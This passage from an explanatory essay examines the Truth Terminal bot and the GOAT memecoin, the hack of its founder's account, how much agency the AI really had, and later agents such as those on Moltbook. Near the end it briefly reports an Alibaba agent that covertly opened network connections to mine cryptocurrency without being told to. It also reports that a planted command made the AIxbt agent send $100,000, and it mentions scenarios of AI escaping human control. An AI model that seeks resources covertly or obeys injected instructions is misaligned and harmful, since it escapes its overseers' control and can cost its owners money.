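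In *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token*, Thuo (2024) blamed the hack on a SIM swap, in which an attacker gets a phone company to transfer the victim's number to another SIM card. Ayrey later said that the attacker had used fake documents to pose as him to the company that managed his website's domain. An attacker who controls a domain can receive its email, including password-reset messages. Ayrey's version is better supported because Thuo was writing on the day of the hack, and Ayrey had more time to find out what happened.

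The fake coin, named after the Infinite Backrooms, peaked at a market value of $25 million. Thuo reports that the hackers made about $600,000 before the coin lost 98% of its value. That was about 2.4% of the peak market value, even though the hackers controlled the promotion and knew when to sell.

Some people suspected that Ayrey had staged the hack. In *ZachXBT's latest investigation*, ZachXBT (2024), a pseudonymous investigator of crypto thefts, found that the attackers had promoted six coins from Ayrey's account over several days and taken $2.178 million. This total is much higher than Thuo's because it covers all six coins. One of the wallets that bought the coins early sent 169 SOL the next day to a deposit address at an online casino. The same address had received money from earlier scams involving the hacked accounts of McDonald's, the singer Usher, the actor Dean Norris and a Japanese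 aquarium. ZachXBT put the losses across more than nine hacked accounts at about $3.5 million.

These links are good evidence that the hack was genuine. Anyone can check the transfers on the blockchain, and the thefts from other accounts began in August, before GOAT existed. The culprit's identity is less certain. ZachXBT accused a former professional Fortnite player from Australia, based partly on recordings of the man gambling and partly on matching the times and amounts of transfers through currency-swapping services. Such matching can be persuasive, but it is an inference, and the accusation is not a court's finding.

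### Imitators

By late October 2024 developers were copying the arrangement. They gave a bot a Solana wallet and had it "officially endorse" a coin, and large holders donated some of their coins to the bot. The Defiant describes this as a way to raise money without venture capitalists' conditions, and says it led to an array of scams. Trevor McFedries, co-creator of the virtual influencer Lil Miquela, launched a bot called Flavia. Its coin reached $68 million within 24 hours, although the bot had posted only twice. Speculators were evidently buying on McFedries's reputation and the hope of another GOAT.

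The Defiant also noted that none of these bots was yet creating its own coins on Pump.fun. Yu's paper, dated 29 October 2024 and listing OpenAI's o1 model as second author, claims that a bot named Zerebro had created one. Yu trained Zerebro on conversations from the Infinite Backrooms and on what the paper calls "schizophrenic responses", and gave it a searchable memory of past exchanges. To make the coin, Yu gave the bot a wallet with a little SOL and a program called Self-Operating Computer, which lets a model control a computer's screen. Zerebro then supposedly filled in the Pump.fun form, submitted the transaction and promoted the coin on social media. The coin reached a market value of $13 million.

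The paper demonstrates very little of this. It includes no screen recording, log or transaction address, and doesn't report how many attempts Zerebro needed or whether a person stepped in. It names measures such as diversity and coherence but gives no scores for them. One of its code samples would fail as printed, because it sets up a memory for lists of 768 numbers while the OpenAI model it calls produces lists of 1,536. Yu attributes the price to viral memes and "psychological anchoring" but doesn't compare the coin with any other. That same month, Flavia's coin rose to five times that value after two posts.

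Zerebro may well have made the coin, since that only required filling in a short form. Matching a log of the session to the blockchain transaction would largely settle the question. Testing the paper's larger claim, that the bot's writing drove the price, would require comparing the coin with similar ones that no bot promoted.

### Who holds the assets

Anyone with a wallet's private key, a secret number that authorises transfers, can move its coins. Software can't legally own property, so some person or organisation has always controlled "the bot's money". In October 2024 the Daily Dot, an internet-culture site, reported that it was unclear who controlled Truth Terminal's wallets and that most of Andreessen's grant had moved through other wallets. That month, Ayrey said he planned to transfer the bot's wallets to legal entities such as trusts. After the hack, he had the assets moved to a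 more secure wallet.

In early 2025 Ayrey set up the Truth Collective. Walker describes it as a future non-profit that will own the wallets, the intellectual property and related digital assets until the law allows an AI to own them. Pirate Wires calls it a foundation that lets the bot enter contracts with the help of human custodians. In practice, the contracts would bind the foundation, and the custodians would decide what to sign.

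The foundation's exact legal form is unclear from the two descriptions. In October 2025 Walker still described Ayrey as "building" it, and its status in 2026 is unclear, including whether it has taken ownership of the wallets. The choice of custodians matters because Ayrey selects among the bot's answers and could also benefit from them. He told Pirate Wires that Truth Terminal had repeatedly offered to give him all its memecoin money.

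## What commentators concluded about AI agents, October 2024 to 2026

In mid-October 2024 the X account AISafetyMemes posted that two AIs had created a meme, and that another AI had become obsessed with it, "spread it like a memetic supervirus" and would soon be a millionaire. Ettinger's Daily Dot article from the same week, *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion…*, traces the viral version of the story to this post. On this reading, a goal-driven language model was so funny and persuasive that people did things for it and gave it resources, which is how many scenarios in which humans lose control of AI begin.

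### Alarm and disbelief

Some evidence supported the alarm. Ettinger quotes a conversation from the Infinite Backrooms in which Truth Terminal lists its goals, including improving itself, getting more computing power and launching a token to raise $5 million. The bot mentions having 8,500 followers, but it had 63,400 when Ettinger was writing, so the conversation probably dates from the summer, well before anyone created GOAT.

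Sceptics replied that this was a story about crypto, because strangers had made and bought the coin and a man had approved the posts. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) called the viral version "fake news" and said that Andreessen had funded a human, "not an automaton". An X user whom Ettinger quotes wrote that the AI "didn't plan or manipulate anyone" and that its $300,000 came from memecoins people had sent it for free, not from trading with Andreessen's grant.

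The objection about free coins is the weakest, because promoters also pay human influencers in free coins, and nobody doubts that those influencers have made money. The objection about planning is harder to answer. In July the bot had described a token that only people who had talked with it enough could buy, but a stranger created GOAT and anyone could buy it. The bot endorsed it after Ayrey asked. A planner might have settled for a substitute, but a model trained on this material could easily list grand ambitions and praise a coin named after its own joke without planning anything.

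Protos goes too far in the other direction by presenting Andreessen and Ayrey as knowingly playing up a good character. Andreessen did acknowledge that his money went to Ayrey, but he also spent months checking whether a human was writing the posts, which he would have had no reason to do if he were only playing along. Protos also attributes the false story to Ayrey's storytelling, although Ayrey had denied making the coin.

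### Who did each step

The claim that an AI made millions covers at least six steps.

| Step | The model's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Wrote the post about Goatseus Maximus | Ayrey chose the training text and published the post |
| Minting | None | An anonymous Pump.fun user made the coin |
| Endorsement | Wrote the endorsement | Ayrey asked for its opinion, and traders kept raising the subject |
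| Publication | Wrote text for posting | Ayrey approved it |
| Buying | None known | Traders bought the coin and gave some to the bot |
| Custody | None known | Ayrey created the Bitcoin wallet and arranged control of the assets |

Ettinger reports that in mid-October Ayrey was still planning to let the bot see its own balance, so it apparently couldn't do so yet. By December, according to TechCrunch's *The promise and warning of Truth Terminal* (2024), both Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council had to approve withdrawals from the wallet that held Andreessen's grant.

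Without the model's posts, which Ayrey didn't write, there would have been no Goatseus Maximus to name a coin after. But the stranger's coin, Ayrey's approval and the traders' money were just as necessary. Ettinger recalls that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had proposed making a million dollars as a new test of machine intelligence. Truth Terminal's wallet passed that sum, but this measures an AI's ability only if the AI did the work that brought in the money.

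Some people agreed that Truth Terminal was much less of an agent than the viral post implied, but still took the episode as an early sign. They expected that more capable agents could one day carry out nearly every step themselves. The agents of 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence about that prediction.

### The hopeful reading

Blockworks suggested that memecoins might help AI companies, which were attracting too much attention and too little money, because "Memecoins turn attention into money." But a coin enriches its holders, and the company that trained the model may not be one of them.

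Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had larger hopes. In ChainCatcher's text of their October podcast, they imagine an AI that raises money for a film and hires the actors, and patients who raise money for treatment through a blockchain. Their most detailed example is a program that monitors energy data and identifies part of North Carolina where $500,000 of solar panels would be profitable. It publishes the addresses and expected returns, and people invest online. They argued that existing payment systems are designed for a human at each end, while cryptocurrency would let machines pay one another, even in tiny amounts.

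GOAT is weak evidence for any of this. Investors in the solar panels would depend on the program being right about costs and demand, and the panels would earn money by producing electricity. GOAT's buyers needed only other buyers to make a profit, and their money went to sellers, not to a project. The episode does show that people will send money to an address they associate with a bot.

Andreessen and Horowitz themselves conceded that GOAT had no intrinsic value. Horowitz thought memecoins were the crypto assets most likely to harm consumers, because a promoter can convince people that a worthless coin is valuable, and he added that AI was very good at that kind of persuasion. Both men complained that American regulators tolerated memecoins while pursuing coins with a practical use. Horowitz also described intense political battles with the regulator, so they were not neutral observers.

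### Hyperstition

In a November 2024 paper, Shanahan and Singler called GOAT "a vivid illustration of the power of hyperstition". The term comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a 1990s group at Warwick University that Nick Land founded with the philosopher Sadie Plant. Land used the term for a belief that helps to cause the thing it describes, unlike a superstition, which he considered merely false. He thought capitalist economies were especially sensitive to hyperstition because confidence affects them strongly.

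The events fit this description closely. Truth Terminal announced that it would write about Goatseus Maximus "until I manifest it into existence", and a stranger made the coin about an hour later. Buyers then raised the price, which drew attention and brought more buyers. All of this can be explained without magic. Shanahan and Singler quote the religion scholar Egil Asprem, who studied the "meme magic" of the 2016 American election and judged its tactics to be "textbook information warfare".

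The concept is less useful for predicting which fictions will come true. Truth Terminal also wrote about buying Andreessen, owning a server farm in a forest and producing a film about the Goatse Singularity, and nobody has reported that any of these happened. One fulfilled prophecy from such a prolific account is weak evidence of any special power, because anyone who makes enough attempts is likely to succeed eventually. The bot's first post on X came 115 days before the one about Goatseus Maximus. Suppose it posted 20 times a day and each post independently had one chance in a thousand of inspiring a successful coin (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one success in those 2,300 posts would be 1 − 0.999^2300, or about 90%.

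Shanahan and Singler's main concern is the combination of hyperstition with people's readiness to treat a language model as a fellow being. They note that believers once needed a medium or a priest to reach a non-human being, but now anyone with a chatbot can talk to one. They expect new religious and political movements to form around AI, and say the consequences are hard to predict.

### Moving a market

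Around the time GOAT passed $1 billion, some writers on AI safety concluded that an AI can manipulate markets without any desire to. Their second example was Russell, a coin that rose about 30% within hours of Truth Terminal's endorsement. They imagined an investment firm connecting its trading software to a popular bot so that the software could exploit small price movements the bot caused.

How far a given amount of buying moves a price depends on the size of the market. In a standard liquidity pool, spending x dollars on a coin multiplies its price by

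(1 + x/D)²

where D is the value of the other currency in the pool before the purchase, and fees are ignored. A 30% rise requires x to be about 14% of D. If D is $100,000, buyers need to spend only $14,000, which a few enthusiastic followers could manage. If D is $100 million, they need $14 million. Shares in large companies don't usually trade in such pools, but there too a bigger market takes more money to move.

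A bot's success with an obscure memecoin is therefore weak evidence of what it could do to the shares of a large company. The firm in the scenario could also hire a human influencer, but a bot can post all day and answer thousands of people at little cost.

### Ayrey's theory of memes

Ayrey thought the important actors might be memes rather than machines or people. In a summary from 21 October 2024 that IQ.wiki reproduces, he describes how two AIs produced a "maladaptive meme virus", which his paper then "ensouled" in a language model. He uses "meme" in Richard Dawkins's original sense of an idea that copies itself from mind to mind, much as a gene passes between generations. He told Agnew that "our memes have us", whereas the bot had written in its endorsement of GOAT that readers' memes did not own them.

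He also told Agnew, "I'm unclear on where the agent is." The agent might be the model, whose humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. It might be the ideas, which strangers had found compelling enough to turn into coins. Or it might be the bot, although it worked only because he chose among its branches. Agnew suggested that agency belongs to groups rather than individuals.

A coin didn't need the Goatse Gospel to succeed, since Fartcoin grew bigger than GOAT without a gospel behind it. Nor did it need Truth Terminal's particular model. Blockworks' *Crypto AI agents are mostly old tech in new packaging* describes Yu's bot Zerebro as having a similar manner and a market value of more than $320 million. The comparison is imperfect because Truth Terminal had started the fashion that these coins followed, but it suggests that traders' appetite for the next joke mattered most, rather than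 planning by an AI agent.

Ayrey built a "memetic theory of alignment" on these ideas. Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend and in accordance with human values. He thinks the large companies pursue it through control, which stops working once anyone can download and retrain a model. Pirate Wires describes his alternative as a balance, in which so many benevolent AIs take part in public discussion that a few bad ones can't dominate it. TechCrunch reports that he compares this to the body's microbiome, where helpful bacteria keep harmful ones in check.

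The theory depends on a feedback loop that Shanahan and Singler also describe. A model learns which AI characters it can play partly from the stories about AI in its training text. If people and bots publish many stories about benevolent AIs, developers will collect them to train the next models, which will then be more inclined to play benevolent characters and write more such stories. Shanahan and Singler also discuss the risk that a model trained heavily on a virtuous character may become easy to push into playing the opposite one. Too uniform a training set may also make the model less capable, which Ayrey's plan partly allows for because he wants the new text to be highly diverse.

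Ayrey's lab, Upward Spiral, was founded to pursue this. According to TechCrunch, it has $500,000 in funding from the investment firms True Ventures and Chaotic Capital and from Scott Moore, a co-founder of the crypto fundraising platform Gitcoin. Its researchers prompt models to write about futures in which AI has not harmed people or the planet. Customers would decide what counts as a good AI. An indigenous group, for example, could train one on its stories and oral traditions. Ayrey is also building Loria, an open-source platform where people and AI agents can talk to one another.

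He told Agnew that the plan would take "several trillion" tokens of aspirational text. A bot writing 50 posts a day of 50 tokens each would need about 1.1 million years to produce one trillion tokens, and a million such bots would need a little over a year. Social media posts alone are therefore an unpromising source. Longer machine-written stories would supply tokens faster, but developers would have to choose to include them.

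There is also little evidence that the method works. Pirate Wires reports that Truth Terminal became "sweet" and generous in conversations on Upward Spiral's forum, but describes no comparison with a model that had not had those conversations. Even if the method works, a majority of friendly bots can counter bad ideas more easily than bad actions. For example, no number of friendly bots would have made a difference when a thief took over Ayrey's X account in October 2024.

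### Personhood and other people's money

Truth Terminal has posted that it is "probably a person", with feelings and desires, and that it should have the right to decide how it is used. Ayrey does not treat such statements as reliable. He told Walker that the bot also claims to be a forest, a god and sometimes Ayrey himself. He still wants it to "own itself" eventually, and set up the Truth Collective with that in mind.

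Fabian Stelzer, who founded a platform for making AI agents, rejects the claim that Truth Terminal is sentient. He told Walker that a person's thoughts and desires continue from moment to moment, whereas a language model does nothing until someone gives it input and is "kind of dead" between prompts. He thinks the audience is suspending its disbelief, and that this may be useful practice for a time when sentient AIs are real.

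Stelzer's argument works well against the idea that Truth Terminal continuously longs for a forest. It is less decisive about whether the model feels anything while it is running, because a process that stops and starts can still involve feeling while it runs. The bot's own statements can't settle this, since a model that plays characters would produce the same statements whether or not it felt anything.

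A legal person doesn't need to have feelings; companies are legal persons. For a bot that owns millions in crypto, the practical questions are who would pay its debts and who would answer for the harm it caused. Under Ayrey's arrangement, people would still be responsible for both.

Kevin Munger, a political scientist at the European University Institute, was more concerned about the bot's owner. He told Walker that cybercriminals would be the first to force AIs on the public, and that Truth Terminal "as an art project" points towards the use of such tools "to convince people to send their owners money". He was not accusing Ayrey of a crime. He accepts the alarmists' point that a bot can attract resources, but sees its owner as the one who benefits.

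Truth Terminal is an imperfect precedent for fraud, because most of its donors knew it was a bot and hoped to profit from its attention. Walker describes an experiment that better supports Munger's worry. University of Zurich researchers ran bots on a Reddit forum to test whether they could change the political views of users who did not know they were talking to machines.

### A promoter's legal duties

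Protos wrote in October 2024 that Ayrey, as "the owner of the US assets", had legal duties concerning securities promotion, truthful advertising, public disclosure and dealings with people under sanctions. It did not cite any laws or explain which assets were American, and Ayrey is a New Zealander.

The part about securities soon looked weaker. On 27 February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, set out their position in the *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* (Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues, 2025, *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities*). They applied the test from a Supreme Court case, SEC v. W. J. Howey Co., under which a deal is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people invest in an enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the entrepreneurial or managerial efforts of others. The staff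 concluded that memecoins usually fail this test, because nobody pools the buyers' money to build anything and the price comes from speculation. A footnote in the statement adds that promoters who mainly hype a coin on social media and get it listed on trading platforms are unlikely to change this.

That footnote describes most of what Ayrey and the bot did for GOAT. A lawyer could still argue that Ayrey did more than hype the coin, because he ran the bot that its popularity depended on. The statement has no legal force, and it says that a definitive answer depends on the facts about each coin.

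It also does not affect Protos's other claims, since federal and state agencies can still pursue fraud under other laws. But the staff said that federal securities laws do not protect people who buy memecoins, and Cieplak and colleagues noted it was still unclear who would oversee these coins.

### The agents that came later

Events in early 2026 at first seemed to match what alarmists had predicted. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that within days the forum's agents appeared to have started a religion and to be plotting against humans. They called the religion Crustafarianism. A memecoin, MOLT, reached a market value of $93 million and then fell by 75%, according to DL News' *What is Moltbook?* Truth Terminal had taken about seven months to become linked to both a religion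 and a memecoin.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that the site's viral stories were also "overwhelmingly human-driven". The software running many of the agents woke them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone posted on a steady schedule, which a human prompt disrupted. The timing of posts can therefore show that someone intervened, but not what they asked for. *The Moltbook Illusion* also notes that one human account could control hundreds of agents.

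*When Agents Talk* (2026) calls this arrangement "delegated agency". People write the files that determine what an agent believes and talks about, and the agent acts on them among other agents, with results its owner may not expect. The term also fits Truth Terminal. The Moltbook agents engaged little with one another. *Autoreflection* (2026) cites research by Yunbei Zhang and colleagues, who classified 88.8% of comments on the site as shallow and found a reciprocity rate of 4.1%.

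Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* proposes a better test of such a religion by asking whether it changes what agents do elsewhere. For example, if the religion forbids using software tools on the Sabbath, the test is whether its followers stop using them that day. Truth Terminal's gospel certainly affected its posts, but the bot could do little besides post.

Agents with more freedom to act provide stronger support for the prediction. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts…* (Marino and Juels, 2025, later updated) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. An attacker used a planted command to make AIxbt, a popular agent with its own cryptocurrency, send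 $100,000 in cryptocurrency.

These cases support the prediction about later agents, but they don't make the viral account of Truth Terminal true. Marino and Juels repeat a version of that account in which an agent received a wallet containing GOAT and raised its value to over $1 million by promoting it. They don't mention Ayrey's approval. Lobstar Wilde spent money by mistake, and no person was there to catch it. The Alibaba agent sought resources but had no audience to persuade. None of these agents is known to have carried out all six steps of the GOAT story.

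Marino and Juels worry most about what happens after an agent goes wrong. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, but on a blockchain there is usually nobody who can do either. Ayrey could at least refuse to publish a Truth Terminal post. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the possible dangers in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey that Juels co-edited. They also judge that meaningful integration of crypto and AI is at a very early stage, and call for research into which threats are realistic.
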